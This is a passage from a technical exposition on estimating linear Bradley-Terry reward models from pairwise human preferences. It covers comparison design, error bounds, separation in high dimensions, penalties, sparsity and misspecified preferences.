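Suppose people compare A with B 500 times and B with C 500 times. Under the true weights, (−1, 0.1), A beats B with probability 0.525 and B beats C with probability 0.269. The standard error of each weight is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons of the pair that tests it:

- second weight: 1/√(500 × 0.2494) ≈ 0.090
- first weight: 1/√(500 × 0.1966) ≈ 0.101

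The penalty for an error is about ten standard errors from zero. The value of an illustration is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so its estimate has the right sign with probability 0.87.

To show reliably that illustrations help, the analyst might require a two-sided test at the 5% level with *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects the effect. The true weight must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, which gives

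n = 2.80² / (0.1² × 0.2494) ≈ 3,150

comparisons of A with B. The 1,540 comparisons in the earlier section, which reduce the margin of error to 0.1, would give a power of only about 50%. With a true weight equal to the margin of error, the estimate is as likely to fall inside the margin as outside it.

The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Detecting a weight of 0.2 would take about 790 comparisons, while detecting a weight of 0.05 would take about 12,600. By the same formula, 40 comparisons of B with C are enough to show that errors lower the reward. A dataset large enough to detect the largest influences on people's choices may therefore be far too small to detect the small ones.

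The choice of pairs also affects these numbers. If people compare A with C and B with D 500 times each, the standard errors of both weights fall to 0.071. Each of these pairs differs in both features, so all 1,000 answers help to estimate both weights. Showing that illustrations help then takes about 4,000 comparisons in total. The first design needs 6,300 because half of its comparisons provide no information about illustrations. Comparing only A with B requires the fewest, 3,150, but provides no information about errors.

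### Optimal design

*Optimal experimental design* turns the choice of pairs into an optimisation problem. Suppose an analyst has a set of candidate pairs whose difference vectors span all d dimensions. A design π assigns to each candidate x a share π(x) of the comparisons, and the resulting comparison covariance is

V(π) = Σ π(x) xxᵀ.

If rewards are nearly equal, the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair with difference vector u is 4uᵀV(π)⁻¹u / n. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest value of xᵀV(π)⁻¹x over all candidates x, which minimises the worst prediction variance. A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of V(π), which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights.

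The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 shows that the same designs achieve both aims. As *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the theorem, the largest value of xᵀV(π)⁻¹x under a D-optimal design is d.

Under any design, the average of xᵀV(π)⁻¹x, weighted by the shares π(x), is the trace of V(π)⁻¹V(π), which is d, so the largest value is at least d. If we move a small share of the comparisons to candidate x by shrinking all existing shares proportionally, the logarithm of the determinant of V(π) changes at the rate xᵀV(π)⁻¹x − d. When the determinant is at its maximum, this rate can't be positive for any candidate, so the largest value is also at most d.

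With the best design, the variance for every candidate pair is at most about 4d/n, regardless of the number of candidate pairs. In the running example, which has six, splitting the comparisons between A–C and B–D makes V(π) the identity matrix. The largest value of xᵀV(π)⁻¹x is then 2, which equals d, so this design is optimal. Splitting the comparisons between A–B and B–C gives a largest value of 4, so that design needs twice as many comparisons to reach the same worst-case variance.

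An optimal design can use too few distinct pairs to test the linear model. Two weights can match any two choice probabilities, so data on A–C and B–D alone can never show that the model is wrong. An analyst who doubts the model should use some of the available comparisons on pairs that the optimal design leaves out.

### Logistic answers and the unknown weights

So far the calculation has ignored differences in reward, which enter the Fisher information through the factor p(1 − p) that multiplies each comparison's xxᵀ. A longer difference vector x makes xxᵀ larger, but it usually also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). The best compromise depends on θ*, which the study is meant to estimate.

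When the reward depends on a single feature that can take any value, a comparison gives the most information about the feature's weight if the two rewards differ by about 2.4, so that the better alternative wins 92% of the time. If the true weight is 1, the alternatives should therefore differ by 2.4 in the feature. An analyst who believes the weight is 0.5 would choose a difference of 4.8 and obtain 42% of the maximum possible information. One who believes it is 2 would choose a difference of 1.2 and obtain 58%.

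The D-optimal design can also depend on the weights in the running example. With the true weights, the equal split between A–C and B–D remains D-optimal for logistic answers. But if an error lowered the reward by 4 instead of 1, one answer would be much more likely than the other in both comparisons. The D-optimal design would then give about 48% of the comparisons to A–B, 42% to A–C and 10% to B–D, and the equal split would need about twice as many answers to match it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Graßhoff and Schwabe that optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model can depend strongly on the unknown parameters.

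One response is to design as if all rewards were equal. The information from each comparison then lies between γ and ¼ times xxᵀ, so the worst-case variance is at most 1/(4γ) times the best achievable. This factor is about 2.4 if rewards differ by at most 2, and about 38 if they can differ by up to 5. Another response is to estimate the weights from a pilot study or take them from older data, then optimise the design for those values. If the analyst also uses the pilot answers in the final fit, the combined list of pairs is no longer fixed in advance.

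### Designs for reward models

Scheid and colleagues take the first approach. They start with a set of prompts, each with several responses, and assume the features are known. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds a nearly optimal design by repeatedly shifting some of the share of comparisons to the pair whose predicted reward difference is currently most uncertain. Annotators then judge all the chosen pairs in one batch, and the analyst fits the reward model's weights once.

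Scheid and colleagues measure success by the largest shortfall, over all prompts, between the reward of the best response and that of the response the fitted model would choose. The fitted model assigns its chosen response at least as high a reward as the best one, so the shortfall is at most the error in the estimated reward difference between the two. These two responses form a candidate pair, so the factor √d from the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem applies to their difference vector. Multiplying it by the error bound for the weights, which is of order √(d/n) in the semi-norm, bounds the shortfall at order d/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of prompts or responses. Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches it up to constants and logarithms.

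Their analysis shows why comparing the most promising responses can be wasteful. Comparing two excellent responses with nearly the same features provides almost no information about the weights, whereas a comparison with a poor response may be very informative. Showing annotators a poor response does no harm, since no user receives it.

Other designs suit other uses of the reward model. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to lists, for studies in which people rank several items at once, and minimises the largest prediction error. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) minimises the total variance over a chosen set of preference differences. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a criterion that compares the uncertainty about each pair with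 the size of its true reward difference. This criterion gives more comparisons to close pairs, for the same reason that the running example needed 3,150 comparisons for a small weight and only 40 for a large one. It again requires knowing θ*.

Han and colleagues go further and choose pairs to improve the trained language model itself. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Generating a response costs much less than having a person judge one, so they propose generating many responses per prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single information matrix. In experiments on synthetic data and two language datasets, their method needed fewer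 labels than common ways of selecting pairs.

How developers generate responses also affects the comparison design. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) analyses comparisons made by sampling $N$ responses and selecting the best. It finds a trade-off between the margin, which is the difference in reward between the compared responses, and the connectivity of the comparisons. The $N$ it recommends depends on which resource is scarcest.

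Finding an optimal design does not necessarily take much computation. For a vocabulary of about 5,000 tokens, the optimisation in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models* took around ten minutes on one graphics processor. Listing every possible question becomes impractical when people rank more than two items, since 100 items form 3.9 million groups of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) avoids the full list with a randomised version of Frank-Wolfe. For very large or infinite sets of pairs, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses an approximate design with only d distinct questions, but the worst-case variance may be larger by a factor of order √d. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) chooses a distribution over prompts and then one over responses to each prompt, and guarantees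 a worst-case value of d² instead of d.

A design assigns each pair a fraction of the comparisons, but a study needs whole numbers. Scheid and colleagues round each pair's number up. The rounding matters when the budget is small, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes finding the best whole numbers as a hard combinatorial problem. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, meaning that a comparison adds less to it when the list already covers that comparison's direction. An analyst can therefore get a good approximation by building the list one pair at a time, each time adding the pair that increases the logarithm most.

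An optimised design greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed when it replaces one that neglects a direction, such as the lopsided design in the previous section. It improves little on random pairs of a moderate number of models, which already form a well-connected graph, like the complete graph in the table above. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, compared an optimised labelling rule with random selection for ranking language models. The rule samples a pair more often when its answer is uncertain and has a large effect on the ranking scores, using choice probabilities estimated from older data or by a language model acting as judge. In 50 simulated runs with a budget of 2,000 labels, the rule's mean squared error was about 4% lower for Bradley-Terry scores, 8% lower for average win rates and 15% lower for a third kind of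 score. The confidence intervals overlapped widely for all three, so the experiment doesn't establish a clear advantage.

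## Wide reward ranges and many features

Even if all six premises are true, the error bound can be too large to be useful. It grows exponentially with the range of rewards that the analyst permits, and it also grows with the number of features. Each problem comes partly from the data and partly from the method of proof or estimation.

### The size of the curvature constant

If the rewards in a compared pair can differ by at most Δ, then γ = 1 / (2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)). The bound on the squared semi-norm error is proportional to 1/γ², so it grows roughly like e^(2Δ). The table shows how many comparisons bring the error below 0.1 for two features, first according to the proven bound with δ = 0.05, and then according to the normal approximation, which gives an expected squared error of at most d/(γn).

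| Largest permitted difference | 1/γ | 1/γ² | Comparisons, proven bound | Comparisons, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 | 118,000 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 57 | 3,200 | 4.2 million | 11,300 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 630 billion | 4.4 million |

This happens because near-certain answers carry little information about the size of a reward difference. If people compare one pair 10,000 times, all the answers agree with probability 0.64 when the difference is 10 and 0.94 when it is 12. An analyst who sees 10,000 identical answers therefore has little basis for choosing between 10 and 12, or between 12 and 50.

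The constant in the proven error bound depends on the range of reward differences that the analyst allows, which may be much wider than the true range. If the true differences never exceed 2 but a cautious analyst allows for 10, the bound becomes about 2,300 times larger, even though the estimate may not change.

### Which part of the exponential cost is real

Estimating a reward difference with a standard error of 0.5 from comparisons of that pair alone takes about 38 comparisons if the difference is 2, 226 if it is 4, and 88,000 if it is 10. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/γ. No estimator can avoid this requirement if every informative comparison is equally lopsided, because the answers contain no more information.

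The second factor of 1/γ is avoidable once there are enough comparisons. The proof in the earlier section used the smallest curvature anywhere in the permitted range. A *local* analysis uses the curvature at θ* instead. It works because the slope of the logistic function changes gradually in relative terms. Since σ″/σ′ = 1 − 2σ lies between −1 and 1,

σ′(t + s) ≥ e^(−|s|) σ′(t).

Let H = F(θ*)/n be the Fisher information per comparison at the true weights, and consider the weight vectors θ that get every compared pair's reward difference right to within 1. For these, the curvature of the average loss f is at least H/e. With h = θ − θ*, the Taylor expansion and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality now give

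f(θ) ≥ f(θ*) − K‖h‖_H + ‖h‖²_H / (2e), where K² = ∇f(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(θ*).

The covariance matrix of ∇f(θ*) is exactly H/n, so the expected value of K² is exactly d/n, and γ doesn't appear. The loss exceeds f(θ*) as soon as ‖h‖_H is larger than 2eK. Because f is convex, the estimate must satisfy

‖h‖²_H ≤ 4e²K²,

provided that all the weight vectors within this distance get the compared differences right to within 1. Converting to the data semi-norm costs one factor of 1/γ, because every pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at least γ. The squared error is then of order d/(γn), and γ depends only on the true reward differences. The cautious analyst no longer pays for the permitted range.

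The proviso makes the result depend on the reward range again. The error in one compared difference is at most ‖h‖_H √(xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ), and xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ can be as large as xᵢᵀΣ_D⁻¹xᵢ/γ. The average of xᵢᵀΣ_D⁻¹xᵢ over the comparisons is d. This argument therefore gives no guarantee until n is at least of order d²/γ, even if the comparisons cover all directions equally well.

The effect of a wide reward range also depends on how we measure the error. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, recall the classical result for the expected loss on new answers of the same kind. In large samples, 2n times the excess of the estimate's loss over that of the true weights follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so the excess averages d/(2n) for any θ*. A wide reward range doesn't raise this average, because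 large errors in estimating lopsided reward differences hardly change the predicted probabilities. The result doesn't specify how large n must be for it to apply.

### Designs that mix close and lopsided pairs

The analysis so far has allowed every compared pair to have a reward gap as large as the largest one. In most datasets, some pairs have similar rewards, and those pairs supply most of the information.

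If the difference vectors are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution and θ* has length b, the reward differences have standard deviation b. When b is large, the share of pairs with rewards close enough to make the answer uncertain is proportional to 1/b. The information about θ* therefore falls polynomially in b, not exponentially. Information about its direction falls like 1/b, and information about its length falls faster, like 1/b³, because the close pairs have small components along θ*.

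With few features and 10,000 comparisons, raising b from 1 to 10 increases the standard error of the length from 0.026 to 0.29 and reduces the angular error in any one perpendicular direction from 0.022 to 0.005 radians. A wider range of rewards makes the ranking of alternatives easier to estimate but the strength of preferences harder to estimate, as Chardon and colleagues also explain.

Finite-sample theorems show the same distinction between normal and more general features. Chardon and colleagues survey an earlier bound for features that are only assumed to be *sub-Gaussian*, with tails no heavier than a normal variable's. It requires n ≥ e^(cb)d for some constant c and limits the excess loss to e^(cb)d/n. They note that some exponential dependence is unavoidable under this assumption. For normal features, Ostrovskii and Bach (2021) replaced the exponential with powers of b. They showed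 that the excess loss is at most b³d log(1/δ)/n once n exceeds a constant times b⁸ log⁴(b) d log(1/δ). This condition is still severe, since b⁸ alone is 100 million at b = 10. Chardon and colleagues lower both powers of b for normal features, and extend their results to some other feature distributions and to models that are wrong.

Yes-or-no features show why an assumption about the features is needed. Suppose each alternative has 100 such features, every compared pair differs in all of them, and the signs of the differences are random. Let θ* have length 10. If a single feature has all the weight, every reward difference is 10 or −10, and each comparison has an information factor p(1 − p) of 0.000045. If all 100 features have weight 1, the differences range widely around zero, and the average factor is 0.039. Each comparison then gives about 860 times as much information, although the pairs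 and the length of θ* are the same. Chardon and colleagues likewise find that with such features the behaviour of the MLE depends strongly on the direction of θ*.

A researcher can also choose the pairs so that few are lopsided. Bong and Rinaldo analyse free scores spaced evenly from −B to B, with comparisons only between alternatives at most W places apart in the ranking. For d alternatives and T comparisons of each chosen pair, the bound of Shah and colleagues is proportional to

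(d³ / (TW³)) e^(4B),

while in Bong and Rinaldo's bound the exponential factor is e^(4BW/d). For 100 alternatives with scores from −5 to 5 and W = 10, the first factor is 485 million and the second is 7.4. (Their bound uses the transformed error described earlier, which matches the ordinary error up to a constant when errors are small.) In simulations with 100 alternatives, the actual error followed their bound much more closely as they varied the score range and W.

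Narrowing the band makes distant alternatives harder to compare, because information about them must pass through more links. For a fixed total number of comparisons n, about TdW, Bong and Rinaldo's bound is proportional to e^(4BW/d)/W². This is smallest at W = d/(2B), where the most lopsided pair differs in reward by 1. This value of W is only a rough guide because it comes from an upper bound. To build such a design, the researcher must already know roughly how the alternatives rank. Bong and Rinaldo suggest that such a design can arise when an online system pairs items using its current estimates, but then the design is no longer fixed.

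### When there are too many features for a finite estimate

In small samples, separation arose by chance, as when five answers happened to agree. With many features, it can be almost certain even with thousands of answers. How likely it is depends on the ratio d/n, the number of features divided by the number of comparisons.

In the simplest case, people answer at random. If no d of the difference vectors are linearly dependent, Thomas Cover's 1965 counting argument shows that the probability that some weight vector agrees with all n answers is exactly the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is one half when d = n/2, and for large n it rises sharply from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as d passes that point. A linear model can therefore fit random answers perfectly when there are fewer than two comparisons per feature.

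When preferences do follow the features, separation starts at a lower ratio. Candès and Sur proved this for normally distributed features with any non-singular covariance matrix. As d and n grow in proportion and the standard deviation b of the reward differences stays fixed, the probability that the MLE exists tends to 1 if d/n is below

h(b) = min_t E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ],

and to 0 if d/n is above it. Here V = YX, where X and Z are independent standard normal variables and Y is 1 with probability σ(bX) and −1 otherwise. The threshold is the same with or without an intercept.

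The formula comes from geometry. Each weight vector v produces a list of n numbers ⟨v, zᵢ⟩, where zᵢ points towards the winner of comparison i, and v separates the answers if none of these numbers is negative. Once we rescale the features to have equal variance, only the component along θ* affects the answers, and the lists from the other d − 1 directions form a random subspace of dimension d − 1. Separation occurs when this subspace meets the cone of lists that can be made non-negative by adding a multiple of the list for θ*. The average squared distance from a random normal point to this cone is about nh(b), which gives the cone an effective dimension of n − nh(b). A random subspace almost always meets the cone if their dimensions add up to more than n and almost never does if they add up to less, so the threshold is d = nh(b).

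The formula gives these thresholds. The second column shows how often people choose the higher-reward alternative, and the last shows how many comparisons a model with 4,096 features needs for a finite MLE.

| Standard deviation of reward differences | Better alternative chosen | Threshold for d/n | Comparisons for 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no better alternative | 0.50 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.44 | 9,300 |
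| 2 | 78% | 0.345 | 11,900 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.185 | 22,000 |

More consistent annotators thus make a finite estimate less likely, because their answers are easier to separate.

Candès and Sur show that the probability drops abruptly from near 1 to near 0, over a range of ratios of order 1/√n, or about 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons. Their simulations with 4,000 observations closely matched the predicted thresholds. Chardon and colleagues point out that this kind of theory holds b fixed while n grows, so it can't be used to detect a requirement such as n > e^b, which would always be satisfied in the limit.

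*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to elliptical features, whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids, and to other models of yes-or-no answers. For other designs, the threshold can be far too high. Suppose each comparison tests only one of 4,096 features, every true weight is 1, and people answer 20 questions per feature. The ratio of features to comparisons is 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.44 for normal features with the same spread of rewards. Yet the 20 answers about a feature all agree with probability 0.0019, so about eight of the estimated weights will be infinite. Making all the estimates finite with 95% probability requires 37 comparisons per feature, a ratio of 0.027.

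### Bias and excess variance below the threshold

Finite estimates can still be biased. In the design with 20 comparisons per feature, the finite estimates of a weight whose true value is 1 average 1.07, and their variance is 0.31 rather than the 0.25 calculated from the Fisher information. Adding features and comparisons in the same proportion does not change the average or the variance. The estimates are too large on average because the log-odds curve steepens as the observed share of wins approaches 1, so an unusually high share raises the estimate more than an equally unusual low share lowers it.

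The bias makes the fitted model overconfident, meaning it predicts probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than the true ones. Chardon and colleagues describe the same tendency when the signal is strong or the data are nearly separated. Standard corrections assume that the bias disappears as n grows. According to *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018), they do not produce valid p-values when the number of features is comparable to n.

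Sur and Candès developed corrections for this setting, assuming normally distributed features. The corrections adjust the tests and rescale the estimates to remove the bias in aggregate. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) explains that the corrections apply only below the existence threshold, because the equations behind them have no unique solution above it.

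### A reward head with 10,000 comparisons

An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues can be compared with these thresholds. They froze the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fitted a linear reward head to its embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for both LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. If Llama-3.1-8B has the same number, d/n is about 0.41.

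With normal features, that ratio equals the threshold at b ≈ 1.3, where people choose the better response 71% of the time. If they choose it more often, the answers almost certainly separate. The ten participants in the first section who repeated 68% of their choices give a rough idea of real annotators. Under the linear model with normal features, that rate corresponds to b ≈ 1.8, where a finite estimate would need about 11,000 comparisons.

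The learned reward differences in the experiment averaged between 8.8 and 11.3, depending on the dataset. Taken literally, a difference of 10 means that people would almost never prefer the weaker response, which is hard to reconcile with how often they contradict themselves. Separation would inflate the differences in this way, because the weight vector would keep growing for as long as training continued. We can't conclude from these figures that separation occurred, though, because the network's features may not be close to normally distributed.

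Theory that assumes a fixed number of features is inaccurate at this ratio. Its most favourable formula for the mean squared error, 4d/n, gives a root-mean-square error of 1.28 in the reward differences. That is almost as large as b = 1.3, the widest spread of true differences for which a finite estimate would exist. The expected extra loss on a new answer, d/(2n), is 0.20. Knowing the true weights at b = 1.3 would reduce the loss by only 0.14 compared with predicting 50% every time, so the fitted model would predict probabilities worse than a constant guess does. The actual error near the threshold is even larger, because the estimate is about to become infinite.

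A head can still rank responses well when its probabilities are far off, because ranking depends only on the direction of the weights. The heads in this experiment did so on most test pairs.

### What penalties recover

Besides keeping the estimate finite, a ridge penalty reduces the error if the analyst has a realistic idea of how large the weights are. To see by how much, suppose all the eigenvalues of Σ_D are 1, treat each answer as carrying the maximum information of ¼, and let each weight have variance c². The best penalty is then ρ = 1/c², and the expected squared error is

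d / (n/4 + 1/c²)

instead of 4d/n. For 4,096 features, 10,000 comparisons and b = 1.3, c² is 1.69/4,096 and the best ρ is about 2,400. The root-mean-square error falls from 1.28 to 0.91, and the extra loss on a new answer falls to about 0.10, so the model now predicts better than a constant guess.

In this balanced case, the penalty multiplies every weight by the same factor, about 0.51. This corrects the overconfidence without changing the ranking of alternatives. When the eigenvalues are unequal, the penalty also changes the ratios between weights, which can improve the ranking.

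Unequal eigenvalues also allow a better error bound. In the proof of Zhu and colleagues' lemma, the number of features entered through the sum

d_eff(λ) = Σⱼ μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ),

where μ₁, …, μ_d are the eigenvalues of Σ_D. The proof replaced this sum with its upper limit d. If we keep the sum, which is called the *effective dimension*, the same steps give

‖h‖²_λ ≤ [ 2d_eff(λ) + 3 log(1/δ) ] / (γ²n) + 8λB².

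Directions with eigenvalues far below λ add almost nothing to the sum. If the eigenvalues fall like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, then 4,096 features have an effective dimension of about 49 at λ = 0.001. For weights of length at most 1, the extra term 8λB² is then 0.008. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie on a low-dimensional surface, and eigenvalues that fall quickly would be consistent with this. An analyst can check how quickly they fall by computing the eigenvalues of Σ_D, which requires no answers. The improved bound still constrains errors only weakly in the directions with small eigenvalues, and it keeps the factor 1/γ².

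Other penalties don't require guessing the size of the weights. The Jeffreys-prior penalty adds half the logarithm of the determinant of F(θ) to the log-likelihood. The determinant falls to zero as the weights grow without limit, so the maximum stays finite even under separation. For a single weight, this penalty is equivalent to adding half a win to each side. If C beats B five times out of five, the estimated penalty for an error is log(5.5/0.5), or about 2.40, instead of infinity.

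### What sparsity recovers

Sometimes an analyst has reason to think that only a few features matter. If at most k of the d weights are nonzero and the analyst knows which ones, the earlier bounds apply with k in place of d. If the analyst doesn't know which ones, having to find them loosens the bounds only logarithmically.

Suppose the estimate is the maximum of the likelihood over all weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries and length at most B. Both the estimate and the true weights have at most k nonzero entries, so their difference h has at most 2k. For any fixed set of 2k features, the earlier proof bounds the error with 2k in place of d. To cover every possible set at once, we divide the failure probability δ by the number of sets, N = d! / ((2k)! (d − 2k)!). The result is

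‖h‖²_D ≤ [ 4k + 3 log(N/δ) ] / (γ²n).

For d = 4,096, k = 20 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 756 with sparsity and about 8,200 without it, so the sparse bound requires roughly an eleventh as many comparisons. The sparse bound grows only with the logarithm of d, so doubling the number of candidate features adds little. It still depends on the reward range through γ.

Trying every set of 20 features is impossible in practice, so analysts usually penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead. This method, called the *lasso*, sets many weights exactly to zero. Its guarantees need further conditions on Σ_D, in particular that the relevant features are not nearly interchangeable with others in the compared pairs. If illustrated responses are almost always long, the lasso may give the weight to length when people care about illustrations.

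Sparsity also depends on the coordinates used for the features. Rotating the feature vectors and the weights together leaves every reward unchanged, but it usually turns a few nonzero weights into many small ones. When each coordinate is a named feature, such as factual errors or illustrations, an analyst can reasonably argue that most of a long list are irrelevant. The coordinates of a network's hidden state generally have no such interpretation, so it is harder to justify assuming that a reward head uses only 20 of them. A ridge penalty avoids this problem because rotation doesn't change the length of the weight vector.

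## Preferences that do not follow the linear Bradley-Terry model

If rewards are linear and answers follow the logistic model, some θ* reproduces every true preference probability. The model is *misspecified* when no weight vector can reproduce them all. The likelihood usually still has a maximum, and a fitting routine still returns weights and standard errors. The estimate also converges as answers accumulate, but its limit depends on which pairs people compared.

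### The closest linear model

Let pᵢ be the true probability that people prefer the first alternative in comparison i. The expected loss per comparison is

If xᵢ is the feature difference between the two alternatives in comparison i, and the first is preferred with probability pᵢ, then the expected logistic loss of θ, averaged over the n comparisons, is (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)), where H is the binary entropy and KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

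The entropy H(pᵢ) measures how unpredictable the answer is, and θ doesn't affect it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probability equals the true one and positive otherwise. The weights that minimise the expected loss are therefore those that minimise the average divergence over the compared pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for pairs drawn at random and for any family of reward functions.

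Let θ† be the minimiser, the *projected weights*. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

Σᵢ ( pᵢ − σ(⟨θ†, xᵢ⟩) ) xᵢ = 0.

The model's errors on individual pairs remain, but they cancel when weighted by the difference vectors. θ† is finite and unique, and the MLE converges to it, if no answer is certain, the difference vectors span all d dimensions, and each pair's share of the comparisons converges.

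The finite-sample bound also holds with θ† in place of θ*, as long as θ† is within the permitted length. The earlier proof required the gradient at the true weights to have mean zero. The equation above guarantees this at θ†, where the gradient reduces to a sum of the terms (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ. Each yᵢ − pᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of width 1, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bound limits the estimate's distance from θ†, but not how far θ† is from describing people's preferences. For general reward functions, Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound that includes both a sampling error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and a misfit, which does not shrink.

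### How the compared pairs change the weights

Suppose responses are short, medium or long, with a single feature equal to 0, 1 or 2. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so people like medium responses best. They choose medium over short with probability 0.731 and long over medium with probability 0.269. Both pairs have a feature difference of 1, so a linear model must give the longer response the same probability of being chosen in each. The projected weight is the log-odds of the average of the two true probabilities.

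| Share of medium–short pairs | Share of long–medium pairs | Projected weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | long, medium, short |
| 75% | 25% | 0.47 | long, medium, short |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | all tied |
| 0% | 100% | −1 | short, medium, long |

No row ranks medium first, because a linear reward in one feature can only rise or fall as that feature increases. People with the same tastes can appear to prefer either more or less length, depending on which questions they are asked.

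The target changes as the mix of pairs changes. Suppose a collector asks 1,000 questions comparing medium and short responses, then switches to comparing long and medium ones. The estimate is near 1 at the switch and near 0 after another 1,000 questions, and it continues to fall towards −1. If the model were correct, the estimates from the two batches would differ only by sampling error.

When the model is correct, a poor choice of pairs makes the estimate less precise, and more answers eventually compensate. But under misspecification, the choice of pairs helps define what the analyst is estimating, and more answers to the same questions won't change that.

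### Preferences that no scores can represent

In the example with three lengths, the Bradley-Terry model holds and only linearity fails, so giving each alternative its own free score would solve the problem. In other cases, no scores fit. According to Pukdee and colleagues, fitting scores exist exactly when the odds of preferring a to b equal h(a)/h(b) for every compared pair, where h is a positive function of a single alternative. The log-odds then add up to zero around any closed chain of comparisons.

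Intransitive preferences break this rule. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey, explain that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose three responses rank as follows on three attributes:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | first | second | third |
| V | second | third | first |
| W | third | first | second |

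A person who usually picks whichever response is better on two of the three attributes will prefer U to V, V to W and W to U. If each of these preferences has probability 0.7, the log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.54. When people compare all three pairs equally often, the projected scores are all equal, and the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. If nobody compares W with U, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that U beats W with probability 0.845, when the true probability is 0.3.

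The scores are equal because, for a fixed list of pairs, the answers enter the log-likelihood only through the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which depends only on how often each alternative won. A cycle adds wins for each member against one opponent and removes the same number against another, so it doesn't change the estimate.

Pukdee and colleagues used this property to test the theory on simulated data. They generated true scores for 16 items with a small neural network and drew comparisons that followed the Bradley-Terry model. For a second dataset, they added up to 20 three-way cycles per prompt, which changed the preference probabilities but not the projected scores. They trained a network of the same design on each dataset and averaged the results over five runs.

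| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the scores, Bradley-Terry data | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Error in the scores, data with cycles | 0.253 | 0.073 |
| Error in the probabilities, Bradley-Terry data | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Error in the probabilities, data with cycles | 0.102 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the projection in both cases, and the difference between their final errors could be due to chance. With 131,072 comparisons, the error in the probabilities was more than twice as high with cycles as without, because no scores can reproduce cycles. These results match the theorem's prediction, but the researchers chose cycles that leave the target unchanged, whereas most misspecification moves it, as in the example with three lengths.

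Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution and the losing response independently from another, as when a developer pairs the output of a good generator with that of a bad one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. A response that makes up 2% of the good generator's output and 0.5% of the bad one's has a score of log 4, or about 1.39. If the developer instead creates the winner by editing the loser, the two are dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be misspecified.

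However, dependence doesn't prove that the model is misspecified. If people compare only A with B and B with C, the loser must be B whenever A wins, so winners and losers are dependent even when every answer follows the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem's converse is only that some other dataset with independent winners and losers would have the same preference probabilities.

### When more data confirms a wrong ranking

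In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give an example in which more comparisons make an analyst more confident of a wrong order. They study how to rank robot policies, the programs that control a robot, by average performance. The first policy completes the task 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time, with each scoring 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The third always gets most of the way, scoring 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The averages are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.85, so the third policy is best.

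Suppose the evaluator prefers whichever policy scored higher on each trial, breaking ties at random. The second policy beats the third whenever it succeeds, which is 70% of the time. The second and third policies also each beat the first 70% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted scores are about 0.58 for the second policy, 0 for the third and −0.58 for the first. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks the second policy above the third, and the confidence intervals shrink around that ranking. In simulations, a correction meant to limit wrong rankings to 5% of cases didn't help. Six runs used a variant of the model that allows for differences between tasks, with 1,000 comparisons per dataset. Five returned a wrong ranking with apparent confidence, and the sixth was inconclusive.

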